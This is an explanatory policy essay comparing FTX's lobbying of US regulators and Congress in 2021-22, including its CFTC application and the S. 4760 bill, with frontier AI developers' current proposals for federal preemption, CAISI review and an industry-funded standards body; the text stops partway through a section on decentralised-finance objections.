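# Crypto lobbying as a precedent for AI firms that seek their own rules

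## What crypto exchanges did, and what AI developers now ask for

A crypto exchange is a company where customers buy and sell digital tokens such as Bitcoin, and it usually holds the tokens for them. In 2021 and 2022 the exchange FTX and several of its rivals asked the US government for rules and tried to shape them by courting regulators, funding political campaigns, backing bills and offering to regulate themselves. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and its founder is now in prison for fraud. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them), now do several of the same things, sometimes with the same donors and consultants. The crypto campaign is a useful precedent because a bankruptcy and a criminal trial made FTX's records public, so outsiders can compare what its executives told lawmakers with what they were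 doing.

The comparison is mainly for legislators, officials, reporters and others who must judge a rule proposed by the firms it would bind. They can first check which regulator the firm wants and how it approaches that regulator, then how the bill it supports differs from the law it would replace. Next, they can check who pays for the campaign, how much of the money the public can see, and what the money achieved. Finally, they can check who would enforce the industry's rules for itself, what the firm's audits cover, which FTX customers had protection and under which rules, and whether AI law contains anything similar.

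The comparison between crypto and AI firms is limited, because a jury convicted FTX's founder of fraud and a request for favourable rules is not evidence of fraud. But lawmakers are in a similar position with both industries, since officials depend on the firms for much of what they know about those firms.

### How an exchange works, and the gap in the law

When a customer deposits dollars or tokens, the exchange credits the amount on its own ledger and keeps the assets in bank accounts and in digital wallets whose keys it controls. When two customers trade, the exchange usually updates its ledger and moves nothing on the blockchain, the shared public record of who owns which token. The balance on the customer's screen is therefore a promise to hand over the assets on request, and it looks the same whether or not the exchange still has them. The arrangement is safe only if customers' assets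 are kept apart from the exchange's own so that the exchange cannot spend them, which is called segregation.

An exchange may also have an affiliate, a company with the same owner. FTX's affiliate was Alameda Research, a trading firm that dealt on FTX alongside the exchange's customers. Such a firm can help a young exchange by quoting prices at all hours, but the owner then has a reason to favour the firm's account or lend it customers' money. A crypto exchange could also act as broker, clearing house and custodian, whereas in US stock markets these jobs mostly fall to separate companies under federal supervision.

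The two federal agencies that might have objected were the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities such as shares and bonds, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates commodity derivatives, contracts such as futures whose value depends on a commodity's price. A spot trade in a commodity, in which the buyer simply pays for it and takes it, involves neither a security nor a derivative. Bitcoin counted as a commodity, so the market in which people bought it on exchanges in 2022 had no federal regulator. The same was true of Ether, the second most traded token. The SEC maintained that many other tokens were securities and therefore under its authority. The exchanges disputed this, and the two agencies competed for authority.

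Rostin Behnam, then the CFTC's chairman, told a Senate Agriculture Committee hearing on 1 December 2022 that in spot markets his agency could act only against fraud or manipulation that had already happened, and that its cases began with outside referrals or tips (*Why Congress Needs to Act*, 2024). It had brought more than 60 crypto cases since 2014 and imposed just over $820 million in penalties, about a tenth of what FTX's customers lost in one month. It could not make a spot exchange register, inspect it, or order it to segregate customers' money. This gap in its powers had done less harm in older commodities such as wheat, where spot markets mostly serve farmers and millers and no one holds the savings of a million individuals.

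### FTX from 2019 to the Supreme Court

Sam Bankman-Fried started Alameda in 2017 and founded FTX with Gary Wang in 2019. Investors valued FTX at a peak of $32 billion in January 2022, and it ranked among the three largest exchanges in the world. As FTX grew, Bankman-Fried campaigned in Washington. He testified to a House committee in December 2021 and to the Senate Agriculture Committee in February 2022, gave tens of millions of dollars ahead of the November 2022 elections, and backed a Senate bill to put spot trading in non-security tokens under the CFTC. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, three days after the elections. A jury found him guilty on all seven counts on 2 November 2023, according to the transcript in the Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive's *Verdict Proceedings*, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in March 2024. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal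 of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026) reported that a federal appeals court upheld the conviction on 12 June 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon. He petitioned the Supreme Court on 10 September. According to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026), the government had until 16 November to respond, and as of 23 October the court had set no date for deciding whether to hear the case.

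The appeals court judges wrote that Bankman-Fried reassured customers, investors and regulators that the funds were safe while he used FTX as "his own personal piggy bank", and they listed political contributions among the things he bought (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). Customers therefore paid for part of the lobbying campaign without knowing it. Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders.

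Bankman-Fried still maintains his innocence and calls the collapse a run on the bank. His defenders can point out that the bankruptcy estate has since paid customers more than it owed them on paper. EconoTimes puts cumulative payments at 105% of customers' allowed claims. But the bankruptcy court valued those claims in dollars at the prices of 11 November 2022, so customers missed the later rise in the tokens they had thought they owned, and some claims remain in dispute. The appeals judges considered repayment irrelevant because, in their view, the fraud on customers was complete once their money went to Alameda, however sincerely he meant to return it, as ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) reported. FTX's stake in the AI company Anthropic became valuable after the collapse and, Molly White writes in her newsletter, substantially helped to fund the repayments.

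Two terms from election law come up in both industries. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. A straw donor makes a political donation in their own name with someone else's money. Straw donations are illegal because they hide who provided the money, and two FTX executives pleaded guilty to offences of that kind.

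### The two requests from AI developers

AI firms want one federal standard to replace the states' separate AI laws through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. They also want their own standards body, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan one called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It would be a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry runs or funds and that writes and enforces rules for its members, with or without backing in law. The best-known American example is FINRA, which oversees securities brokers under the supervision of the SEC, a government agency.

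The federal government already tests AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. On 29 September 2026, AI companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), a set of voluntary commitments. But the binding American rules written specifically for frontier developers are mostly state laws, which preemption would cancel.

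In 2022, crypto exchanges asked Congress to fill a regulatory gap. States licensed them, mostly as money transmitters, but no state's rules came close to what the CFTC requires of a futures exchange, so almost any federal regime would have added to those rules. By contrast, a federal AI standard could add to the existing rules or subtract from them, depending on its text.

### What counts as regulatory capture

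Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Governments can do things no firm can do alone, such as tax, subsidise, bar newcomers from a trade and fix prices. An industry therefore has reason to want that power used in its favour, and it can offer politicians votes, campaign money and jobs in return. The public bears the cost but seldom resists, because each person loses too little to make it worth finding out. Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s and on occupational licensing, among other cases. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes his conclusion that, as a rule, the industry gets the regulation it wants, "designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

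On Stigler's account, a firm that asks for regulation is probably asking for protection from competitors. Dickinson, a law professor, extends this to AI. He expects statutes written for a new technology to entrench the companies large enough to shape them, and he would rather leave AI to general law on fraud, contract and injury. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counters that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades, and that a central AI regulator would also face pressure from schools, hospitals, lawyers and media companies whose income AI threatens. The point about other interest groups is good. The historical point is weaker now that three leading developers are planning a standards authority, though their plan need not be an attempt to exclude competitors.

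In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a higher standard for proving capture. Anyone who alleges it must say what the public interest required, in terms that others could dispute. They must then show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry intended the shift and worked for it. Lobbying records are evidence only of the industry's intent and effort. Carpenter also described a form that Stigler's paper neglects, corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. Capture could therefore produce more regulation, such as a licensing regime that only incumbents can afford, or less, such as a federal law weaker than the state laws it cancels.

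By this standard, FTX tried to influence regulation but did not capture it. Its favoured bill never became law. Senator Debbie Stabenow, the bill's sponsor, told the December 2022 hearing that it would have made FTX's conduct illegal. If she was right, Bankman-Fried was lobbying for a law that would have banned what he was doing, and his support was poor evidence of whether the bill was good or bad. Legislators still had to read the text and compare it with the alternatives.

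### Early evidence on AI, and what came after

The first close look at regulatory capture in US AI policy was *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, for which Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts in January and February 2024. The experts were two current or former congressional staff, five researchers, six people from US civil society and four from European and British think tanks. The team did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence and asked what to add and which channels mattered most in AI policy.

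| Channel | What it involves | Interviews naming it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners, panels | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding research and supplying its computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts, or releasing the flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to technical or social prestige | 7 |
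| Media capture | Influence on policy by way of the press | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, speaking invitations | 4 |

These figures count mentions of each channel, not how much influence passes through it. The sample was small, the team chose it partly for convenience, and the prepared table may have prompted some of the mentions. The low count for donations also reflects its date, early 2024. One expert who mentioned donations cited Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm and large crypto investor, which had announced in 2023 that it would fund candidates who shared its views on technology policy.

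Most of the experts did not think that US AI policy was already captured. Their main worry was corrosive capture, meaning weak rules, exemptions for particular companies, or no rules at all. Only three discussed the use of AI policy against competitors, and one of these thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer suggested that a large company may want its existing practices written into law so that its rivals must bear the same costs. The same person recalled a hearing at which a crypto exchange's delegation, which included former senior officials, gave Congress useful expertise mixed with material that suited the company. Nobody suggested that AI companies were trying to shape regulatory institutions, and this finding is now the most dated, given the plan for SAFA.

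Later studies have larger samples but less evidence from private meetings. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) defined 27 patterns of corporate capture and searched for them in 100 news articles about the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, all between 2023 and 2025. They found 249 cases. The most common involved the claim that regulation stifles innovation, or the evasion and contentious reading of existing laws on matters such as privacy and copyright. A company that calls a rule red tape fits one of these patterns even if the criticism is fair, so the total shows how often industry pressure appeared in the press but does not answer Carpenter and Moss's question about the public interest.

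Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined a fully documented channel, the written comments that US agencies invite on proposed rules and requests for information. They gathered 2,664 substantial comments from 40 such proceedings and extracted the evidence each one cited. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence overall than other commenters, the opposite of what we would expect if companies were swamping regulators with technical material. Universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone give little support to the idea of capture through information. Their data do not show which comments changed a rule, and they cover only proceedings that an agency had already opened. Agenda-setting, the channel that Wei's interviewees named most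 often, can happen before a proceeding opens.

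## Which regulator a firm wants, and how it approaches that regulator

FTX began its approach to the CFTC in October 2021, when its American arm bought LedgerX, a crypto derivatives exchange and clearinghouse that had held CFTC registrations since 2017. A clearinghouse stands between the buyer and seller of a contract and guarantees payment to both. FTX needed no registration of its own, and it faced little scrutiny as the buyer. Behnam told the Senate Agriculture Committee in December 2022 that such a takeover required "essentially a notice filing, at best". Senator Kirsten Gillibrand pointed out that the agency's rules did not require disclosure of who ultimately owned the buyer. The rules also gave the agency no power to attach conditions to the sale or block it.

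On 6 December 2021, FTX asked the CFTC to change the registration terms of a company it had renamed FTX US Derivatives. Two days later, Bankman-Fried testified before the House Financial Services Committee.

### The application to clear trades without brokers

LedgerX's customers had to deposit the full amount they could lose, according to the CFTC's (2022) request for public comment. FTX wanted to let them trade on margin, which means depositing less than they could lose. In an ordinary futures market, a customer who wants $10,000 of Bitcoin futures might deposit $1,000 with a broker called a futures commission merchant. If the price falls 8 per cent, the customer loses $800 of the deposit and the broker demands more money. If the customer cannot pay, the broker owes the clearinghouse the money, so the broker's capital absorbs the loss first.

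FTX proposed that customers deposit collateral directly with the clearinghouse instead of going through a broker. Software would check each account every 30 seconds, around the clock. If an account held too little collateral, the software would sell the customer's position in pieces until the remaining collateral covered what was left of it. In *Permissibility and Benefits of Direct Clearing Model under the Commodity Exchange Act* (2022), a letter to the head of the CFTC's clearing division, FTX US Derivatives argued that existing law already allowed this.

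There were serious arguments for and against the plan. Brokers are slow, closed at weekends and sometimes fail, and a system that closes losing positions early leaves fewer debts to collect. But automatic selling pushes a falling price lower, which triggers more automatic selling. Better Markets (2022), a public-interest group, objected that the plan would draw more small speculators into markets that had historically served producers and buyers of physical goods. The established exchange operator CME also opposed it, and its chief executive argued against Bankman-Fried at a House Agriculture Committee hearing in May 2022. CME had a commercial interest in opposing the plan, but that did not make its objections wrong.

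The officials reviewing the software could not see that FTX exempted its affiliate Alameda from the same kind of safeguard. When the CFTC sued Bankman-Fried in December 2022, it alleged that Alameda's account on the main FTX exchange, outside the United States, was exempt from automatic liquidation and had an almost unlimited line of credit. Officials would not have learned this in meetings about LedgerX unless someone at FTX had volunteered it.

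### Ten meetings and two former commissioners

Behnam reported that he and his team met Bankman-Fried and his colleagues ten times in 14 months, always at FTX's request and about the application. Nine meetings were in Washington and one was at a conference in Florida. There were also two phone calls and several messages, some about scheduling and others announcing that FTX had answered a division's questions. Behnam called the company "dogged". These figures leave out FTX's meetings with CFTC staff, which he could not count.

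Bankman-Fried's own estimate was much larger. *SBF is about to be grilled by Congress* (Schwartz, 2022) reported his claim that he had spent "tens of thousands" of hours with the commission. Fourteen months contain only about 10,000 hours, nights included, so the figure could be true only of a whole team's work, and it may have been a boast. Even as a boast, it advertised the firm's relationship with the regulator.

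FTX also recruited former CFTC officials. Mark Wetjen, a former commissioner and acting chairman, joined FTX US in November 2021 as head of policy and regulatory strategy, according to GARP's *Former Financial Regulators Dive Deeper into Crypto*. Jill Sommers, a commissioner for six years under Presidents Bush and Obama, joined the board of the derivatives subsidiary. In the company's announcement, reported in The Block's *FTX US Derivatives adds former CFTC commissioner to board*, she credited FTX with leading the effort to become "the most regulated digital asset exchange in the world". The GARP article also lists Brian Quintenz, who joined Andreessen Horowitz within weeks of leaving the CFTC in 2021, and William Hinman, a former senior SEC official who joined the same firm. In 2025 President Trump nominated Quintenz to chair the CFTC, then withdrew the nomination.

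None of this won FTX the CFTC's approval. The agency published FTX's request, received about 1,500 comments and held a public roundtable on clearing without brokers. The company's lawyers withdrew the application on 11 November 2022, the day of the bankruptcy. Markets Media's *LedgerX Withdraws Clearing Application* (2022) included the agency's notice that it had never approved the request. Behnam said that staff had not reached a recommendation. An agency can therefore meet with a persistent applicant many times and still not approve its request. But the application had been pending for only 11 months, and no one can know what the CFTC would have decided in 2023.

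The agency also learned very little about FTX itself from the meetings. Senator Chuck Grassley asked how the CFTC had missed the company's complete lack of controls. Behnam answered that his authority to ask questions did not extend beyond LedgerX, which was in good order, and that no whistleblower had come forward about FTX. FTX could tell the agency whatever it liked, but the agency could not demand the accounts of the companies that were losing the money.

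### What FTX and the CFTC stood to gain

In 2022, Bankman-Fried praised a Gillibrand bill that would have put the CFTC in charge of crypto, according to The Intercept's *FTX-Backed PACs Expand the Crypto Lobby in Congress*. He told *The Washington Post* that the agency "makes a lot of sense" as crypto's regulator because its officials were experienced, competent and knew the market well. Jeff Hauser, who runs the watchdog Revolving Door Project, replied in the same article that much crypto trading was trading in securities, which the SEC had regulated for almost 90 years.

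The SEC's chairman, Gary Gensler, held that nearly every token except Bitcoin was a security. On his view, the issuers of most tokens on an exchange had to make regular disclosures, and the exchange had to register under rules that keep trading, brokerage and custody apart. The CFTC regulates through broad principles and leaves firms more room to decide how to meet them. An exchange that listed hundreds of tokens and ran its own custody business therefore had a commercial reason to prefer the CFTC.

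FTX had a further reason to prefer the CFTC, which became visible only later. It had issued its own token, FTT, and Alameda's balance sheet depended heavily on it. Asked which agency would have authority over FTT, Behnam said the SEC would, because the token's design looked more like that of a security. He also testified that the SEC could already require segregation for security tokens. So FTX was steering Congress towards an agency that would probably have had no authority over the asset that brought it down. No public evidence shows that Bankman-Fried chose the CFTC for that reason, and the commercial explanation is sufficient.

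The CFTC also stood to gain from the Senate bill that FTX supported, which would have widened its authority and let it collect user fees from the exchanges, at a level set by Congress. The agency ran on $320 million a year voted by Congress, while the SEC had roughly six times as much and recovered its costs through fees on the markets it supervised. An agency that gains authority and income from a bill is a poor independent judge of the bill's quality, even if all its officials are honest. Senator Dick Durbin warned of a different danger, that Bankman-Fried and others like him would spend heavily to keep regulation light, and that the politicians they paid would decide the agency's budget.

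Behnam denied that he was seeking a "power grab" and rejected the label of soft-touch regulator, pointing to more than $2.5 billion in penalties in the 2022 fiscal year. His record supports him on enforcement against fraud. It is weaker evidence that an agency of that size could have taken on a retail market with millions of customers in the 12 to 18 months he estimated for writing the new rules.

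### The Bahamas, and Coinbase's alternative

FTX's main exchange already had a regulator, the Securities Commission of The Bahamas. In 2020 the country had passed the Digital Assets and Registered Exchanges Act, one of the first national laws written specifically for crypto businesses, which let them register with the commission. FTX's local company registered in September 2021, and Bankman-Fried moved the headquarters from Hong Kong to The Bahamas. The government welcomed a large employer, and in April 2022 the prime minister joined Bankman-Fried to break ground on a new headquarters, for which FTX had announced a $60 million budget.

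On paper, the Bahamian arrangement was stronger than the American one because the commission had authority over the exchange itself. A legislator who asked in 2021 whether FTX was regulated could truthfully have been told that it was. In practice, though, the commission was supervising a company of FTX's size from a country of about 400,000 people, under a new statute with few details on how an exchange must hold customers' tokens. It learned of the missing money on 9 November 2022, when the FTX executive Ryan Salame told it that customers' assets had gone to Alameda. The next day it suspended the company's registration and asked a court to appoint a liquidator. In 2024 the Bahamas replaced the law with one that has fuller rules on custody.

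In September 2021 the SEC threatened to sue Coinbase, the largest American exchange, over a planned product that would have paid customers interest for lending out their tokens. Coinbase dropped the product. A month later it published a proposal asking Congress to remove digital assets from existing securities and commodities laws and put the whole market under a single new federal regulator, assisted by a dedicated self-regulatory organisation.

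FTX wanted Congress to choose an existing agency, which had already registered one of its subsidiaries and knew its staff. Coinbase, which had recently quarrelled with the SEC, wanted a new one. A new agency would have ended the dispute over which tokens were securities, but it would have started with no precedents or experienced staff, and the industry would have been by far the best informed of the groups lobbying it. Neither preference is damning by itself. A legislator can learn more from the regulator a firm wants to escape, because the firm usually knows exactly which of that regulator's rules it cannot or will not meet.

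### What AI developers have asked for

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability and revoke licences. He also proposed safety standards and independent audits, and said that smaller companies and open-source projects below the threshold should be exempt. At the same hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM said she did not think a new agency was needed. Two years later, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval for releases would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

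By June 2026 the company had settled on a position in between. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asks Congress to make CAISI permanent and, once the office has the skills, to require developers to submit the most capable models to it for review before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a model. If it missed its statutory deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI sensibly argues that a new institution should take on duties only as it becomes able to perform them. But the default means that an underfunded CAISI would bind no one, and the companies would have no particular reason to lobby for its budget.

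OpenAI released its plan a day after a White House executive order on frontier models and in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a markup of the plan written for the Institute for Security and Technology. The order had put the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service, in charge of evaluating the risks. Altman praised the order in public, while Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company would press the president to move the job to CAISI. *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that Lehane cited CAISI's "sophisticated testing" and said that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic already had a close relationship with the office.

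FTX could have said nearly the same of the CFTC in 2022. But there are better reasons to prefer CAISI to the NSA. The NSA works in secret and specialises in signals and cyber operations, whereas CAISI is a civilian office that can publish its methods and can consider biological risks or loss of control over a system as well as hacking. Someone with no stake in OpenAI could reasonably choose CAISI too. The missing veto does deserve suspicion, because the government was already exercising an informal one. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* describes how, in June 2026, the administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models, which have advanced hacking skills, and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. The group calls the result a de facto licensing scheme.

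Semafor reported in June that OpenAI was also pushing for uniform legislation in key states, which would amount to a national framework without Congress, and the company publicly confirmed this six weeks later. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, called the strategy "reverse federalism" and named California, New York and Illinois as its models. The states would require published safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. He wrote that they should leave highly technical reviews and the management of major national security risks to federal experts. Under this plan the states would collect documents, and only a federal office would test models, without the power to stop them. FTX never had a comparable strategy, perhaps because state money-transmission licences were of little use to it as a template.

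Anthropic's request differs most on enforcement. Anthropic (2026) set out a framework in which an unnamed government "Agency" would receive annual certifications and could seek civil penalties that grow with a company's global revenue. Anthropic says there should ultimately be a way to block or deter models that pose significant catastrophic risks, and it offers options ranging from fines to a ban on further releases. It also lists ways to restrain the agency, such as making it go to court for each remedy. Because Anthropic names no agency, it is hard to accuse it of choosing a friendly one. But the hardest decision, how much power the agency should have, remains open to later lobbying.

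Google wants a regulator that does not exist yet, an industry-funded watchdog modelled on FINRA. Demis Hassabis, who then led Google DeepMind, wanted it operating before the end of 2026, and said that what he had heard from the administration was "very positive", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Three days after he published the idea, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal also modelled on FINRA, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Whether the White House took the idea from Google or was already working on it, the two had begun to talk before outsiders saw a proposal.

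Meta has shown its preferences mostly by what it turns down. It declined to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, arguing that the code went beyond the law it was meant to explain. But it has accepted the Accord's voluntary deadlines for auditors and safety teams.

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in both crypto and AI, is mainly concerned with which level of government makes the rules. Its *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* argues that Congress should take over all law on how models are designed and built and how they perform, because a patchwork of state rules burdens large companies but could cripple start-ups. The firm does not need to ask for a particular agency if it can reach the officials who direct all of them. *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reported that by February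 2026 the firm was regularly the first outside group that senior White House officials called when weighing decisions that might affect AI companies.

### A former SEC chairman at the head of the task force

In October 2026 Trump chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a White House task force on AI. Combs (2026), in *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*, notes that Clayton once chaired the SEC. He held that post from 2017 to 2020, and because the SEC supervises FINRA, he knows from the government's side how the arrangement that Google wants to copy works. That experience may make him favour the model, or it may equally make him alert to its faults. It isn't evidence that AI companies picked him or that he will favour their plan. Before the SEC he was a corporate lawyer, and as its chairman he brought cases against crypto companies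 over unregistered token sales.

Clayton's present position is a better guide than his past one. The task force reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead…* (2026), and is not a statutory agency. So far it has mainly produced a set of dates by which six companies have promised to act. Stan (2026) points out in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. One of the vice chairs, Scott Kupor, was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz before he entered government in 2025. For someone studying influence, that is more useful to know than Clayton's time at the SEC, and a list of the matters from which Kupor has recused himself would be worth requesting.

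### Three things to check

Regulators cannot learn a new industry without talking to it. Behnam made this defence well. He pointed out that the law obliged him to consider FTX's application, that the idea would have affected every derivatives market, and that he was also open to meeting the heads of rival exchanges, academics and public-interest groups. Senator John Boozman said that he and his staff had held at least 240 meetings in a year on their crypto bill. The argument is stronger for AI, since outsiders can examine an unreleased model only if its developer provides it, and most people who know how to train one work for a handful of companies. If legislators treated every meeting as a sign of capture, regulators would end up ignorant. The important questions are whether the public can see the meetings, who takes part and what the agency can do afterwards.

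**Meeting logs.** CFTC chairman Behnam counted his ten meetings with FTX by reviewing his calendar after the firm had failed. At the hearing, Grassley asked whether he had made the calendar public, and Behnam offered to send it to the committee. A monthly public list would have shown in early 2022 how often this applicant was meeting with the agency. The CFTC had done something similar a decade earlier, when it posted its outside meetings on the new swaps rules. A useful log gives the date, names and subject of each meeting, includes staff as well as the chairman, and covers pending applications and draft bills. A log for AI would also need to include the White House task force and CAISI, where much of the contact takes place.

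**Moves between agency and firm.** Federal law permanently bars former officials from representing anyone before the government on a specific matter they handled personally, and senior officials may not lobby their old agency for one year. Neither restriction would have affected Wetjen or Sommers, who had left the CFTC six and eight years before they joined FTX. The rules don't stop a recent official from advising a company behind the scenes either, so Quintenz could lawfully join Andreessen Horowitz soon after leaving office. In AI, people will also move from companies into government, because OpenAI's blueprint recommends temporary "tours of duty" there for researchers and engineers. CAISI probably needs them. Officials must stay out of matters that affect their own finances unless they obtain a waiver, and normally out of matters involving an employer they left within the past year. But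 one year is a short restriction for an engineer whose company expects them to return.

The CFTC could levy large penalties, but in spot crypto markets it could act only after a fraud had occurred. The same distinction between the size of a regulator's penalties and when it can act is useful for assessing the AI proposals.

| Regulator | Can it look inside the firm? | Can it penalise? | Can it stop the product? |
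|---|---|---|---|
| CFTC, over spot crypto exchanges in 2022 | Only in a fraud or manipulation inquiry | Yes, after the fact | No power to require registration first |
| CAISI today | Tests models by agreement with developers | No | No |
| CAISI under OpenAI's plan | Mandatory tests of the most capable models | The plan wants penalties but assigns them to no agency | No |
| The unnamed agency in Anthropic's plan | Detailed security records on request; outside evaluators see the models | Yes, rising with revenue | Left as an option |

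How much a regulator can do with any of these powers depends on its funding. A draft House bill would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI and move it out of the standards institute that now houses it, according to LawAI, a legal research group. That is less than a third of the CFTC's 2022 budget, and CAISI would have to test the products of some of the best-funded companies in the world. The $100 million would also be only a ceiling, and Congress would still have to approve the money each year.

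## Comparing the bill a firm supports with the law it would replace

A firm that backs a bill usually talks about what the bill would add. A legislator also needs to know what the law already requires and what the bill would cancel. A simple table can show this, with a row for each duty and columns for present law, the proposal and the net change. It needs to include existing duties that the bill would remove, because supporters have little reason to mention them and the clause that removes them is often near the end of the text. The table can also show who would bear each change. A new duty adds no expense for a firm that already meets it, and may benefit that firm considerably if only its competitors would struggle to comply.

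### What FTX's bill would have changed

Senator Debbie Stabenow introduced the bill that FTX favoured on 3 August 2022, with John Boozman, Cory Booker and John Thune as co-sponsors. The U.S. Senate's *Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act of 2022* (2022), or S. 4760, would have given the CFTC authority over spot trades in "digital commodities", a term that included Bitcoin and Ether and excluded securities. Bankman-Fried promoted the bill so publicly that CoinDesk's *The 'SBF Bill'* (2022) called it by his initials. It also had support from outside the industry, including from Phillips (2022) of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, who testified in its favour that September.

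For tokens that were commodities, the comparison comes out like this:

| Duty | Law in 2022 | S. 4760 | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | State licences, mostly as money transmitters | Registration with the CFTC, which replaces the state licences | Federal supervision gained, state supervision lost |
| Customers' property | No federal rule; New York barred its licensees from using or lending it | Kept apart from the firm's own; the CFTC may allow lending of tokens | A large gain in most states, a possible loss in New York |
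| Dealings with affiliates | No federal rule | The CFTC must write rules to limit conflicts of interest | A gain, of a size left to the CFTC |
| Records and inspection | The CFTC could look only in a fraud or manipulation inquiry | Five years of records, open to the CFTC at any time | A large gain |
| Fees | No federal fee | Platforms cover the yearly cost of their supervision | A new cost for exchanges |

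The bill would have required brokers, custodians, dealers and trading facilities, which it together called platforms, to register. FTX's American exchange, FTX US, would have had to register. So would a trading firm like Alameda if it operated in the United States, because the definition of a dealer included anyone who "makes a market" in a digital commodity. The definition also covered companies that took in customers' tokens and promised to return them, such as the crypto lenders that had failed earlier that summer.

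The rules on customers' property were the strongest part of the bill. A platform would have had to treat the property as the customer's, account for it separately and keep it out of the firm's own funds. Neither the platform nor any bank holding the property for it could have used it to benefit anyone but the customer. Platforms could have invested customers' dollars only in US government debt or other investments that the CFTC approved. If a platform went bankrupt, its customers would have had the same bankruptcy protections as futures customers. But the bill would also have let the CFTC write rules allowing platforms to lend out customers' tokens. The limits in any such rule would have mattered a great deal, as Alameda's borrowing shows.

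The bill was weaker on affiliates because it did not stop an exchange's owner from also owning a trading firm that dealt on the exchange. Under the U.S. Senate text, the CFTC would have had to require safeguards "to minimize conflicts of interest", including those involving affiliates that issued tokens, made markets or held assets. The agency could even have required legal separation between different kinds of platform. But FTX and Alameda were already separate companies on paper, so that remedy would have changed little without strict limits on lending between them. After the collapse, Behnam told senators that Congress should tighten this part of the bill.

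An exchange could also have listed a new token by certifying that it complied with the law. Trading would have begun 30 business days later unless the CFTC intervened, and the agency could have paused the listing for up to 90 days to study it. If the CFTC was too short of staff to act in time, an exchange could therefore have started trading a disputed token as a commodity, although the SEC could still have claimed the token as a security. OpenAI's plan would similarly let developers benefit if CAISI missed a deadline.

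The fees had fewer problems. Each year the CFTC would have set them to match what Congress had budgeted for supervising crypto, and larger platforms would probably have paid more. The Senate Agriculture Committee's *Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act of 2022 (S.4760) Section-by-Section* confirms that the agency could have spent the money only on its digital commodity work. Courts could not have reviewed the rates, which would have protected the agency's funding from lawsuits by exchanges.

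The last pages of the bill's main section would have exempted registered platforms from state law on money transmission, virtual currency and commodity brokerage, though not from state laws against fraud. In most states this would have removed little. The exception was New York, whose 2015 virtual-currency rules required a licensed company to hold the same type and amount of tokens as it owed its customers, and forbade it to lend or use them unless the customer directed it to. FTX US had no New York licence, and federal registration would have let it operate there. The bill would also have replaced the state's flat ban with a federal rule that the CFTC could loosen, a change that a senator counting only the new duties would have missed.

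### Why decentralised-finance groups opposed it

In decentralised finance, or DeFi, users of an exchange such as Uniswap trade through software on a blockchain and keep their own tokens, so no company holds their assets as FTX did. S. 4760 would have required a trading facility to provide "a centralized market", keep full records, and appoint a chief compliance officer to certify an annual report under penalty of law. Software cannot meet these requirements unless someone takes responsibility for it. The bill's definitions exempted people who only validate transactions on a blockchain, but had no similar exemption for people who write trading software.

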